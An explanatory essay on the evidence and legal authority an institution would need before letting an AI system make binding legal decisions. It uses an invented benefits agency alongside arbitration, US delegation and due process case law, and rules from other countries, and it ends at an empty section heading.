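# What Evidence Should Justify Giving an AI System Legal Decision Authority

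## What it means for an AI system's decision to be binding

Government agencies, courts and private tribunals make decisions that change people's legal positions. For example, an agency may refuse a disability payment, a board may renew a licence, or an arbitrator may order a builder to repay a client. Some of these institutions now use or test AI systems to summarise files, draft reasons or suggest outcomes, on the condition that a person makes the decision. An institution could go further and let an AI system's output take legal effect by itself. How much it should have to prove first depends on how much power it would hand over, and "letting the AI decide" can mean several different things.

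Decision authority is the power to change a person's legal position, for example by granting or denying a claim, imposing a fine, making an order or issuing a licence. An AI system can contribute to a decision without having this power. Its output is advisory if a person with authority must adopt it before it has legal effect, and binding if it takes effect without that step. A binding decision need not be final, because someone may still be able to appeal it. A claimant whose benefit is stopped goes without the money from that day, even if a tribunal overturns the decision months later.

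### Five degrees of authority

Several arrangements lie between an AI system that types letters and one whose decisions are final. To compare them, this section uses an invented benefits agency that decides 100,000 claims a year and is considering whether to let an AI system decide them. All figures for this agency are assumptions.

| Degree | In the benefits agency | If no official does anything | Output |
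|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI drafts | An official chooses the outcome; the AI system prepares summaries and writes the letter | There is no decision | Advisory |
| 2. The AI recommends and an official decides | The AI system proposes a refusal with reasons; an official adopts, changes or rejects it | The claim waits | Advisory |
| 3. The AI decides unless an official intervenes | The refusal takes effect after five working days unless an official stops it | The refusal takes effect | Binding |
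| 4. The AI decides subject to appeal | The refusal takes effect at once; the claimant may appeal to a person | The refusal stands unless the claimant appeals | Binding |
| 5. The AI decides finally | The refusal takes effect and nobody can reopen its merits | The refusal stands | Binding |

An AI system is making decisions, not just giving advice, if its output takes effect when no official acts. Consider two offices, one where the system recommends and one where it decides unless an official intervenes. They might have identical software and staff, and in both an official can read every claim before the claimant hears anything. But if the official is ill, overworked or inattentive, a claim in the first office waits. In the second, the system's refusal goes out, and a person loses a payment that no human chose to refuse.

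The scale ranks legal power, not how closely people examine the AI's outputs. Sign-off is an official's formal adoption of an AI output, whether or not the official examined it, and someone who signs a hundred recommendations an hour cannot examine much. A colleague whose only power is to intervene, but who has time to read, might well catch more mistakes. The signature alone doesn't show how many errors sign-off catches, so an institution has to measure this.

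Appeals protect people unevenly because the claimant has to seek the correction, and may be sick, short of money or unaware of the right to appeal. Claimants who receive money in error have no reason to complain, so an agency that relied on appeals alone would hear about some of its wrongful refusals and almost none of its wrongful payments.

A final AI decision is easiest to imagine in arbitration, where the parties to a dispute agree that a neutral private decision-maker will settle it and courts enforce the resulting award. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, explained in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that American courts can overturn an award only if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or showed bias. Courts generally cannot examine the reasoning. An AI system that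 issued such awards alone would therefore come very close to making final decisions. Scholars disagree about whether American law permits this. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, concludes that courts cannot enforce such awards under the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 statute on arbitration agreements and awards, as it now stands. Szalai, in *Stranger Disputes*, concludes from the same Act that an AI arbitrator's award should be binding and final.

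One institution can also use several degrees at once. The benefits agency might let the AI system grant claims, subject to later checks, but only recommend refusals. An institution can also move a single type of decision along the scale over time, as Utah is doing in a pilot on prescription renewals. It is therefore more useful to consider a particular type of decision at a particular degree than to ask whether an agency "uses AI to decide".

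### Two current arrangements

The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body that administers private disputes, offers what it calls an AI arbitrator. According to its launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the association trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. It opened the service in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone, without witnesses, and both parties must agree to use it.

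A case begins with the parties' arguments and evidence. The AI system summarises them, and each party checks and corrects the summaries. The system then analyses the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can give feedback on the analysis. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the system next drafts an award with brief reasoning. The award may include damages and lawyers' fees. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and signs the result. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

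The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator recommends an outcome, and a person decides. It does more than draft in the narrow sense, because its draft includes who wins and how much they are awarded. The association's wording varies. Under its rules, the parties consent to have the AI arbitrator make "a preliminary decision", but on its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, the association says that the tool makes no case decisions and that a human arbitrator always decides the outcome. Both descriptions fit a system that only recommends, since nothing binds the parties until the human arbitrator signs.

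It is harder for outsiders to see how much the arbitrator contributes. The parties never see the draft award or the analysis of key issues. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, they also agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in any later lawsuit. A losing party would therefore have little evidence of whether the arbitrator had rethought the draft or merely signed it.

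One small procedural decision under the same rules is further along the scale. The AI system selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster, and selects a replacement if the first cannot serve. Its choice takes effect without a person adopting it, unless someone intervenes. The association may direct the system, and a party may object on grounds such as bias, in which case the association removes the arbitrator. The choice of arbitrator matters, but the association's assurances about human judgment concern the award, which comes later.

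Even when a person signs a decision, a court may find that they did not fully make it. In April 2026, the Superior Court of Quebec overturned an arbitration award that rested on legal sources an AI tool had invented. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court found the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power". According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no state court seems to have overturned an award drafted by AI before. The invented sources exposed the delegation, which would have been much harder to detect if the arbitrator had uncritically adopted a draft with genuine citations.

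Legislators may draw the line between advice and decision in yet another place. California's Senate passed a bill in January 2026, SB 574, that would forbid arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. The Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* carried a warning that the bill would make the association's tool "virtually unusable". That would be true only if preparing a draft award counts as part of deciding, whereas the association treats the draft as help with a decision that remains wholly human. The prohibition on delegating decisions survived later amendments, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*. The legal tests that separate advice from decision vary between jurisdictions, and an institution cannot expect a court to accept whatever label it chooses.

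The judges of England and Wales take a more restrictive position. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026 by Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, says that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the central safeguard, which is that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output in judicial work and remains fully accountable. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the judiciary also prohibits AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion.

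The English courts are therefore at the drafting end of the scale. Their pilots have covered summaries, transcripts, redaction, chronologies, document analysis and plainer wording. A tool like the American association's, which weighs the evidence and proposes a winner, would be hard to reconcile with the ban on displacing judicial reasoning. A judge who formed a view before consulting the tool might argue otherwise. Even the permitted uses may affect the outcome without recommending one, because a chronology that omits one letter can change how a judge sees a case.

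Rose reports that the judiciary's pilots tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking their outputs required. This is useful evidence about an assistant whose work a judge will verify. An institution that planned to remove the judge would need to know how often the system reaches the wrong result when nobody checks it. Neither the English judiciary nor the American association has proposed removing the judge.

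### Who has to prove what

In a trial, a worker who sues for unpaid wages has the burden of proving that the employer owes the money. The standard of proof in an ordinary civil case is that the claim is more likely than not to be true. Both terms also apply to the transfer of decision authority, but who has to prove something and what they have to prove are different.

The institution that wants to transfer the power must now prove its case. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is missing. If the benefits agency carries the burden and has no good evidence, its officials keep deciding claims. Claimants and critics do not have to show that the AI system is dangerous. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the institution makes the transfer, and it can vary even when the burden stays with the same party. A legislature might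 require much stronger evidence before an AI system may stop someone's income than before it may extend a library card.

The worker also has to prove only one past event, whereas the agency has to prove something about a large number of future decisions, most of them on claims that nobody has yet filed. Its evidence will therefore be statistical, and even very good evidence will be compatible with thousands of individual mistakes. For that reason, the agency should measure the AI system against a comparator, meaning the decision-maker it would otherwise use, rather than against perfection. The comparator can be officials alone or officials with AI advice. An agency whose officials already work from AI recommendations should normally choose officials with AI advice, because that is what the AI system would replace.

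### Errors and evidence

A wrongful denial is the refusal of a claim that the agency should have granted, and a wrongful grant is the approval of a claim that it should have refused. Suppose the agency's officials wrongly deny 8 of every 100 claims and wrongly grant 6. In a year with 100,000 claims, they would make 8,000 wrongful denials, 6,000 wrongful grants and 86,000 correct decisions. Because these rates are shares of all claims, the share of refusals that are wrong would be higher than 8 in 100.

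The rates of wrongful denials and wrongful grants have to be reported separately. The officials are 86% accurate overall, but an AI system that wrongly denied 13 claims in every 100 and wrongly granted only 1 would have the same accuracy and would refuse 5,000 more eligible people every year. Both rates depend on a reference standard, the method for settling what the correct decision was, such as a panel of experts who decide each claim independently.

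An agency can't practically have experts decide every claim again, so it has to estimate its error rates from a sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range around such an estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. Suppose experts re-examine 400 randomly chosen claims and find 32 wrongful denials. The estimated rate is 8%, with an interval of roughly 5% to 11%. With 4,000 claims and the same error rate, the interval would narrow to roughly 7% to 9%. An agency would need the larger sample to show a small improvement over its officials.

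Evidence about the AI system itself comes in three main kinds. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with scored answers, such as 1,000 old claims that experts have already decided. Adversarial testing is a search for inputs that make the system decide wrongly, such as a medical letter with misleading wording. A track record is the system's results on real cases in ordinary use.

Institutions and their suppliers can easily blur these together, or offer figures that bear on something else. In its fact sheet *AI Arbitrator* (2025), the American Arbitration Association said that its system resolved disputes 20–25% faster and at least 35% more cheaply, based on "early testing". As of March 2026 the system had still not issued its first award, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The reported savings therefore came from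 tests, not from completed cases. The association also gave Bloomberg Government a different estimate, that the time would fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, or by 40–50%. Both time estimates measure speed, but a party who lost a case would also want to know how often the draft awards are right.

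## Checking whether the law allows the transfer

An agency might have no legal power to let an AI system decide claims, even if the system could decide them more accurately than any official. When a legislature gives a power to a minister, an agency or a court, it also chooses who will answer for its use, and the recipient can't always delegate the power, or pass it on. Much of the case law on delegation concerns coal companies, telephone regulators and government clerks, so institutions have to work out by analogy what it means for software.

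Suppose that the invented benefits agency is an American federal agency and that Congress has instructed its head to decide disability claims. Congress has then already transferred power once, to the agency. The agency would transfer it again if it let an AI system's output bind claimants, and American law has different rules for the two transfers.

### From Congress to the agency

The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, which may not hand it to anyone else. But Congress may let an agency work out details and apply the law, as long as Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The US Supreme Court restated this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Judges generally check whether Congress has made clear what policy the agency must pursue and what limits apply to its authority. They also check whether the standards are definite enough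 for courts and the public to tell if the agency has followed the law. Congress must give more guidance when the power affects the whole national economy than when it concerns a narrow technical matter, such as which grain elevators count as "country elevators".

Agencies rarely fail this test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the Supreme Court has upheld even an instruction to set "fair and equitable" prices. In June 2026 the justices declined to hear a case in which they could have modified or replaced the test, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*.

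A statute that defines disability and lists the evidence a claimant must supply would easily pass the test. But we would learn little about the AI system from that result, because the test concerns the authority Congress gave the agency, not whether the agency uses clerks or software. The test would bear on AI more directly if Congress itself authorised automated decisions and let the system's output determine the eligibility rules.

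### From the agency to a private party

A stricter rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, applies when government power goes to someone outside government. It began with *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* in 1936. Congress had let the largest coal producers and the miners in each district set wages and hours across the industry by agreement. The Supreme Court struck the law down, calling it delegation "in its most obnoxious form", because it let some companies regulate competitors with opposing interests.

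Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement because the boards "function[ed] subordinately" to the commission. Private parties could therefore advise, as long as officials kept the power to decide.

*Consumers' Research* addressed how much those officials must do. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies a contribution that pays for service in poor and rural areas. A private non-profit company estimates the programme's costs and adds up the companies' expected revenues, and the FCC uses these figures to set the rate. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. The Supreme Court said it was enough that the company's recommendations could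 not take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

If the same reasoning covers software, the Constitution's limits on private power would not require an agency to show that the officials who sign its AI system's recommendations ever disagree with the system.

The ruling gives much less support to an agency that wants refusals to take effect unless an official intervenes. The challengers argued that the private company's figures became law through the FCC's silence, because an FCC rule treats the published rate as "deemed approved" after 14 days. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reading because the FCC had already reviewed the projections, set the rate and published it before the 14 days began. The 14 days only gave the FCC a last chance to reconsider. Under the benefits agency's plan, a refusal would receive no approval other than five working days of silence.

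### The dispute over horseracing

Lower courts have since disagreed about a private body whose decisions take effect before any government review. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 gave a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC must approve the Authority's rules on doping and track safety, but the Authority can impose fines and suspensions without FTC approval. An administrative law judge (an official who hears cases inside an agency) and then the FTC can review those penalties afresh.

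The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, first struck the Act down in 2022 because the FTC could not overrule the authority's policy choices, even on the kinds of horseshoes allowed in races. Congress responded by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), all three appeals courts to consider the amended rulemaking system have accepted it.

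Courts disagree about enforcement. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that later review of a sanction did not make the private horseracing authority subordinate to the FTC. Judge Duncan wrote in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) that before the FTC reviewed a sanction, private investigators could have searched a horse owner's property, charged the owner and imposed a fine without government approval. A penalty applies immediately unless an official pauses it, and some owners settle before the FTC sees the case. Duncan compared this to a city that let car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, where the enthusiasts would be enforcing the speed limit even if the police department reviewed the fines afterwards.

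The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. BloodHorse's *Sixth Circuit Again Holds HISA Constitutional* quotes Judge Sutton as saying that the Act gives the FTC "the final say" over its key rulemaking and enforcement provisions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court also reasoned that the FTC could use its rulemaking power to supervise enforcement more closely, for example by requiring the authority to ask permission before it acts. The Sixth Circuit's task was easier because the challengers had attacked the Act as a whole and so had to show that no application of it could be valid.

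Both sides and the federal government have asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision, which the government wants reversed. The petitions were pending on 8 September 2026. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold in the meantime.

The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would make it harder for a benefits agency to defend letting an AI system refuse claims subject to appeal, because the claimant would lose the payment before any official looked at the file. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning would support the agency much better. But the analogy isn't exact, because the Fifth Circuit was worried about private people making enforcement choices outside the government's control, whereas an agency can rewrite its software's instructions, take a claim away from it or switch it off.

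### Whether an AI system counts as an outsider

The statute that gave an agency the power must also allow the transfer. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington considered an FCC order that let state regulators decide where local telephone companies had to share parts of their networks with competitors. The court presumed that an agency may delegate its powers to its own subordinates. It presumed that an agency may not delegate them to outsiders, including public bodies such as state regulators, unless Congress has clearly authorised it. Outsiders may pursue their own aims, and the public may lose track of who is responsible.

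The same court accepted that outsiders may gather facts and give advice, but warned agencies against rubber-stamping decisions made by others. This warning is compatible with *Consumers' Research*, despite the apparent conflict, because *U.S. Telecom* concerns a particular statute and *Consumers' Research* concerns the Constitution. An agency whose officials sign every AI recommendation without reading it may therefore satisfy the Constitution's limits on private power and still exceed its authority under its statute.

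An AI system doesn't fit neatly into either of the court's categories. It isn't a subordinate official, because it has no post, takes no oath and can't be disciplined, and it isn't a private party with a business to protect. A model that the agency runs on its own computers, with settings that only agency officials can change, is most like office equipment. But if a company hosts the model and can alter it without the agency's agreement, the company is an outsider that can influence every decision. A court might then focus on the agency's contract with the company rather than on the software. An agency that wants to avoid the rules on private delegation should at least control which version decides its claims and when that version changes.

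The Appointments Clause of the Constitution could also limit a transfer. It covers officers, meaning people who hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority under federal law. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent, unless Congress allows a simpler method. Software holds no position and nobody can appoint it, so the clause does not apply to it directly. But in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the administrative law judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission are officers. If the commission replaced them with an AI system, no properly appointed person would be exercising their authority. A court could treat the official who installed the system as the real decision-maker, or hold that an officer must decide each case. Replacing clerks who apply routine eligibility rules would be less of a problem because most of them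 are not officers.

The horseracing litigation raised a related disagreement over whether the Appointments Clause covers people who run private bodies. The Fifth Circuit held that the clause did not cover the horseracing authority's directors because the authority is private. *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, a Reason Foundation brief in the case, argued that the test should be the power a person exercises rather than the private label. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry, 2026) takes the same view. If courts adopted that view, an agency would find it harder to avoid the clause solely on the ground that its adjudicator is a machine.

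Someone harmed by an improper delegation also needs a way to challenge it, and suing the person who delegated may not work. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a Nevada litigant alleged that a state judge had handed a ruling over to AI entirely. The litigant argued that such a ruling was not a judicial act, so judicial immunity did not protect the judge from being sued. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reported in August 2026 that federal judge Gloria Navarro had rejected the argument, because issuing a decision in a pending case is a normal judicial function however the judge arrives at it. Navarro did not decide whether the state judge had used AI, or whether a judge may do so. Immunity from a damages claim also doesn't settle whether an appeal court would let such a ruling stand.

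### The case that American law permits it

*Regulating by Robot* (2017), by Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, makes the fullest argument that agencies can lawfully use machine learning to decide. Machine learning software finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions. Coglianese and Lehr observed that programmers must give such a system a precise mathematical objective, such as minimising a certain kind of error. Officials who use one therefore have to state their aim more exactly than the intelligible-principle test has ever required. On private delegation, they argued that the danger in *Carter Coal* was self-interest, and that an algorithm has no business interests of its own. They also compared algorithms to the measuring instruments agencies already rely on. Officials choose the goal and the data, and remain responsible for the results.

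That argument is persuasive for the systems it addressed, but parts of it fit newer ones less well. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to adjust its behaviour. Neither training objective specifies a country's benefits policy. The agency supplies that policy in written instructions, which the model may misread as a clerk might. The agency could therefore no longer claim that the mathematics supplied an intelligible principle, though it could still point to the statute as one.

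A supplier paid by the agency has interests even if its software has none, and training can produce behaviour that nobody intended. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) starts from the second risk. It compares AI systems to government agencies, which often know more than the legislatures and courts that oversee them and sometimes drift away from the purposes they were created to serve. Legislatures and courts have long used administrative law to give agencies enough freedom to be useful while keeping them under control.

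Caputo draws lessons from this experience for delegating decisions about AI governance. People should delegate for specific, limited purposes and keep some matters for themselves. Relying on someone else's greater expertise is not always a mistake, and overseers who can't judge whether an answer is correct can still insist on a proper procedure, including honest reasons. Affected people should be able to take part. In one of Caputo's examples, an AI system researches and proposes the level of risk at which a company must test its models more thoroughly, and an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal.

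For the benefits agency, these lessons would favour consulting claimants before the system starts work and giving it a narrow written mandate, such as "decide whether the claimant's income is below the limit", over a general power to decide who deserves help. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and leaves decision rules to later work. The comparison is weakest on sanctions. A legislature can question an agency's head in public or cut the agency's budget, and officials know this when they decide. An AI system has no career or budget to lose, so the pressure has to fall on the people who run it.

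### How other countries answer

Under British law, an official can make a decision that Parliament has assigned to a minister. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company complained that an official, not the minister, had decided to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal held that ministers can't personally take every decision Parliament gives them, and that a responsible official's decision is legally the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for the choice of official. Software probably doesn't count as a responsible official in this sense, but section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the minister's benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

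The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without such a provision. An official entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that appeared to settle a tax debt, including interest, for a lump sum. The taxpayer paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest. The Federal Court held by two to one that the letter recorded no decision about the interest. A decision needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and no official had gone through the mental process. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought that the legal idea of a decision had to develop along with automation.

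On the majority's reasoning, a fully automated refusal might not be a decision, so the claimant could be unsure what to appeal. Australian legislators have avoided this problem in several fields by treating the computer's output as an official's decision. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, for example, allows the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each decision as the department head's own. This settles who is legally responsible, but it makes the department head responsible for decisions that no person has seen.

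In Germany, the rules depend on the type of decision. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if another legal provision authorises it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An authority could automate a fee set by a fixed table, but not a decision whether to waive the fee out of fairness. For social benefits, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code lets an authority fully automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The authority must still take account of relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automated process would miss. The German equivalent of the invented agency would therefore have more room to automate than section 35a alone suggests.

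Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law. If the agency used health data, which it would almost certainly need to decide disability benefit claims, stricter conditions would apply.

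Having a person sign off on an automated decision may not take an organisation outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a woman who had been refused a loan sought information from SCHUFA, the German credit agency that had given the lender a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there could otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the lender would not know how the score was produced and the credit agency would not have to explain it.

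An agency that passes a supplier's recommendations to hurried officials could therefore get opposite answers in the United States and the European Union. Under *Consumers' Research*, the official's approval counts however readily it is given, while under *SCHUFA* the recommendation may already be the decision. It is less clear how far *SCHUFA* extends to software and staff within a single agency, because the case involved two separate organisations.

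The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that generally allow significant automated decisions, as long as people receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, including health data, so the reform would give an agency that checks incomes more room to automate than one that assesses disabilities.

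The European Commission proposed its own change in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The draft rewrote Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, and made clear that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal could become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed. Even if adopted as drafted, it would have changed little for a benefits agency, which would still need a law authorising its automated decisions.

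### Whether these rules set a standard of proof

None of the rules described so far sets a maximum error rate for a system. If the benefits agency's AI system wrongly denied 4 claims in every 100, half the 8 assumed for its officials, Section 35a would still prohibit it from making a discretionary decision. If the system instead wrongly denied 20 in every 100, Australia's section 6A would still treat each refusal as the department head's own. Claimants would need some other ground for a challenge, such as a lack of due process or of adequate reasons.

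Performance figures can matter little to whether a delegation is legal. In *Consumers' Research*, the U.S. Supreme Court called the number of times the FCC had revised the private company's estimates legally irrelevant, and noted that the number was hard to interpret anyway. Rare revisions might mean that nobody was paying attention, that the two bodies had settled their differences informally beforehand, or that the company's task was so narrow that there was little to dispute. The Court did not need to know which explanation was true, because the FCC had the legal power to reject the estimates, but an institution that wants to know whether its officials' sign-off catches mistakes would have to find out.

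Delegation rules don't address accuracy because they exist to make sure that the public can identify who holds a power and hold them to account. A very accurate decision-maker that nobody authorised would defeat that purpose. Because the rules don't test accuracy, an agency can't treat legal permission as evidence that its system is good enough.

There are partial exceptions. Under the GDPR's preamble, organisations that profile people should use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors, but a preamble is not binding by itself and this one sets no threshold. Governments can also set conditions about evidence through internal policy. For example, a directive from Canada's Treasury Board ties federal departments' duties to a system's likely impact.

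Germany's tax code lets tax offices issue fully automated assessments. If an office uses automated risk management to choose which returns an official examines, the code requires at least that officials fully check the cases the system flags and a sufficient number of randomly selected ones, and that the authorities regularly review whether the system achieves its purpose. Random checks can reveal mistakes that the system would never flag. The code does not set a limit on how many mistakes are acceptable.

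## Building the record a court will ask for

Unlike the delegation rules, two other parts of American public law can require agencies to produce evidence. The Constitution's guarantee of due process protects people from losing benefits through unfair or unreliable procedures. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 lets courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Neither sets a maximum error rate, but under both, courts ask questions that an agency can't answer well unless it has measured how often its AI system is wrong.

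### Due process and the risk of error

In 1972 a state agency concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that a disabled worker named Eldridge had recovered, and his benefits stopped. Eldridge argued that he was entitled to a hearing first. He lost in the U.S. Supreme Court, but *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set the test American courts still use to decide how much procedure the government owes a person. Courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision together with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

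The person's interest depends on how much they would lose and for how long. The Court thought disability recipients generally needed their payments less than welfare recipients did, because disability benefits did not depend on financial need. It also accepted that someone wrongly cut off could wait more than a year for a final decision. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridge family had lost their home to foreclosure and were sleeping in one bed. An agency can collect evidence on this factor by recording how long corrections take and asking successful appellants what happened while they waited.

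An agency can also measure the risk of error, although the figures in *Mathews* show how easily people can disagree about it. Claimants won 58.6% of appeals against decisions that the agency had already reconsidered once. Reversals made up 12.2% of all denials, or 3.3% after the government excluded mistakes corrected on reconsideration. The U.S. Supreme Court treated these rates as relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not always mean that the first decision had been wrong. Because many people never appeal, an agency would learn more by having experts review randomly chosen claims using only the original evidence.

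The value of a safeguard is the number of wrong decisions it would prevent. Suppose the invented benefits agency expects its AI system to refuse 40,000 claims a year, 6,000 of them wrongly. It could have an official read each refusal before it takes effect, at $30 a claim, or $1.2 million a year. If the officials caught 2,400 of the mistakes, preventing each wrongful refusal would cost $500. If they caught only 300, because they were rushed or trusted the system too much, it would cost $4,000, and the agency should look for a better safeguard. These figures are assumed, but a real agency could estimate the share of mistakes its officials catch by planting known errors in their work and counting how many they find.

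The government's interest includes the money and staff time that extra procedure would require. The Court also gave "substantial weight" to officials' good-faith judgment that their procedures were fair. That deference helps agencies, but officials who have never tested a system have little basis for such a judgment.

*Mathews* has limits as a source of evidence requirements. The case concerned hearings rather than software, and the claimant already received benefits. The Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection, although most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have said they do.

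### Explaining the choice

In 1981 the US car safety regulator withdrew a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Manufacturers planned to fit almost all cars with automatic belts that people could easily detach, and the regulator doubted these would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*, Justice White (1983) explained that the withdrawal was unlawful because an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The regulator had never considered requiring airbags alone, even though it still believed they worked.

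An agency replacing officials with an AI system could make the same mistake. If its tests show that the system is good at identifying valid claims but poor at refusing invalid ones, the obvious alternative is to let it grant claims and leave refusals to officials. Ignoring that option would be hard to defend, even though *State Farm* doesn't require an agency to study every conceivable one.

The regulator also argued that the benefits of automatic belts were too uncertain. White accepted that agencies often have to act on incomplete evidence, but held that citing "substantial uncertainty" was not enough. The regulator had to explain the evidence it had and, generally, why it was acting before looking for more. The Court also refused to consider reasons that lawyers had thought of after the regulator made its decision. A benefits agency therefore can't justify its decision to switch on an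 AI system with a first accuracy study commissioned after it is sued.

Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, notes that courts have applied this duty for over a century, though lawyers now dispute its future. But courts review final agency actions, and an agency may argue that installing software is only internal management. A published rule adopting the system, or an individual refusal, would give claimants a clearer action to challenge.

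Each refusal also needs its own reasons. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court gave welfare recipients hearing rights that include a statement of the reasons for the decision and the evidence relied on. Language models make such statements easy to write, but a model can produce a fluent explanation that doesn't match what determined its answer. An agency should test whether the stated reasons predict the outcome. For example, if a letter gives a missing payslip as the reason for refusal, adding the payslip to the file should change the decision.

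### The argument that untested AI is already unlawful

Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, argue that an agency probably violates existing law if it adopts AI without evaluating it. Their *Administrative Law Review* article, which concerns American unemployment and food benefits, gives three reasons. First, nobody can carry out the balancing that *Mathews* requires without error rates. Second, an agency that hasn't looked at accuracy, differences between groups or the consequences of mistakes has failed to consider important aspects of the problem, which makes its decision arbitrary under *State Farm*. Third, procurement rules direct federal agencies to plan tests of what they buy and to try out AI products before choosing one.

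Ho and colleagues propose a cycle that begins before the agency chooses any software:

1. Measure how accurate, fast and accessible the existing service is.
2. Choose a tool that addresses its worst weaknesses, after consulting the people who will use it.
3. Try the tool on a small, representative group while continuing to measure the human service.
4. Compare the two, adjusting for differences in the cases each handles.
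5. Decide whether to adopt the tool, and keep checking random samples afterwards.

They illustrate the cycle with a chatbot that answers claimants' questions. For systems that decide claims by themselves, they would require much more, including tests for bias, field experiments or randomised trials, and regular human review.

Their best evidence that agencies can do this comes from the US tax service's telephone helpline. In 1989 the service tried software that guided staff through the questions to ask callers, and early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. Government auditors then noticed that the service had not checked whether staff had used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office put the burden of proof on the service and refused further money until it had done more testing.

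During the pandemic, Wisconsin used a predictive tool to clear holds on unemployment claims. State auditors projected weekly error rates for the tool of 5.5% to 26.8%. The rate for ordinary decisions was 29–33% on a federal measure, but Ho and colleagues point out that it is unclear how the figures compare, because the federal measure also counts procedural faults such as inadequate explanations. Without an error rate for ordinary decisions measured in the same way as the tool's, nobody could tell whether the tool was an improvement.

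### Why courts may not demand much

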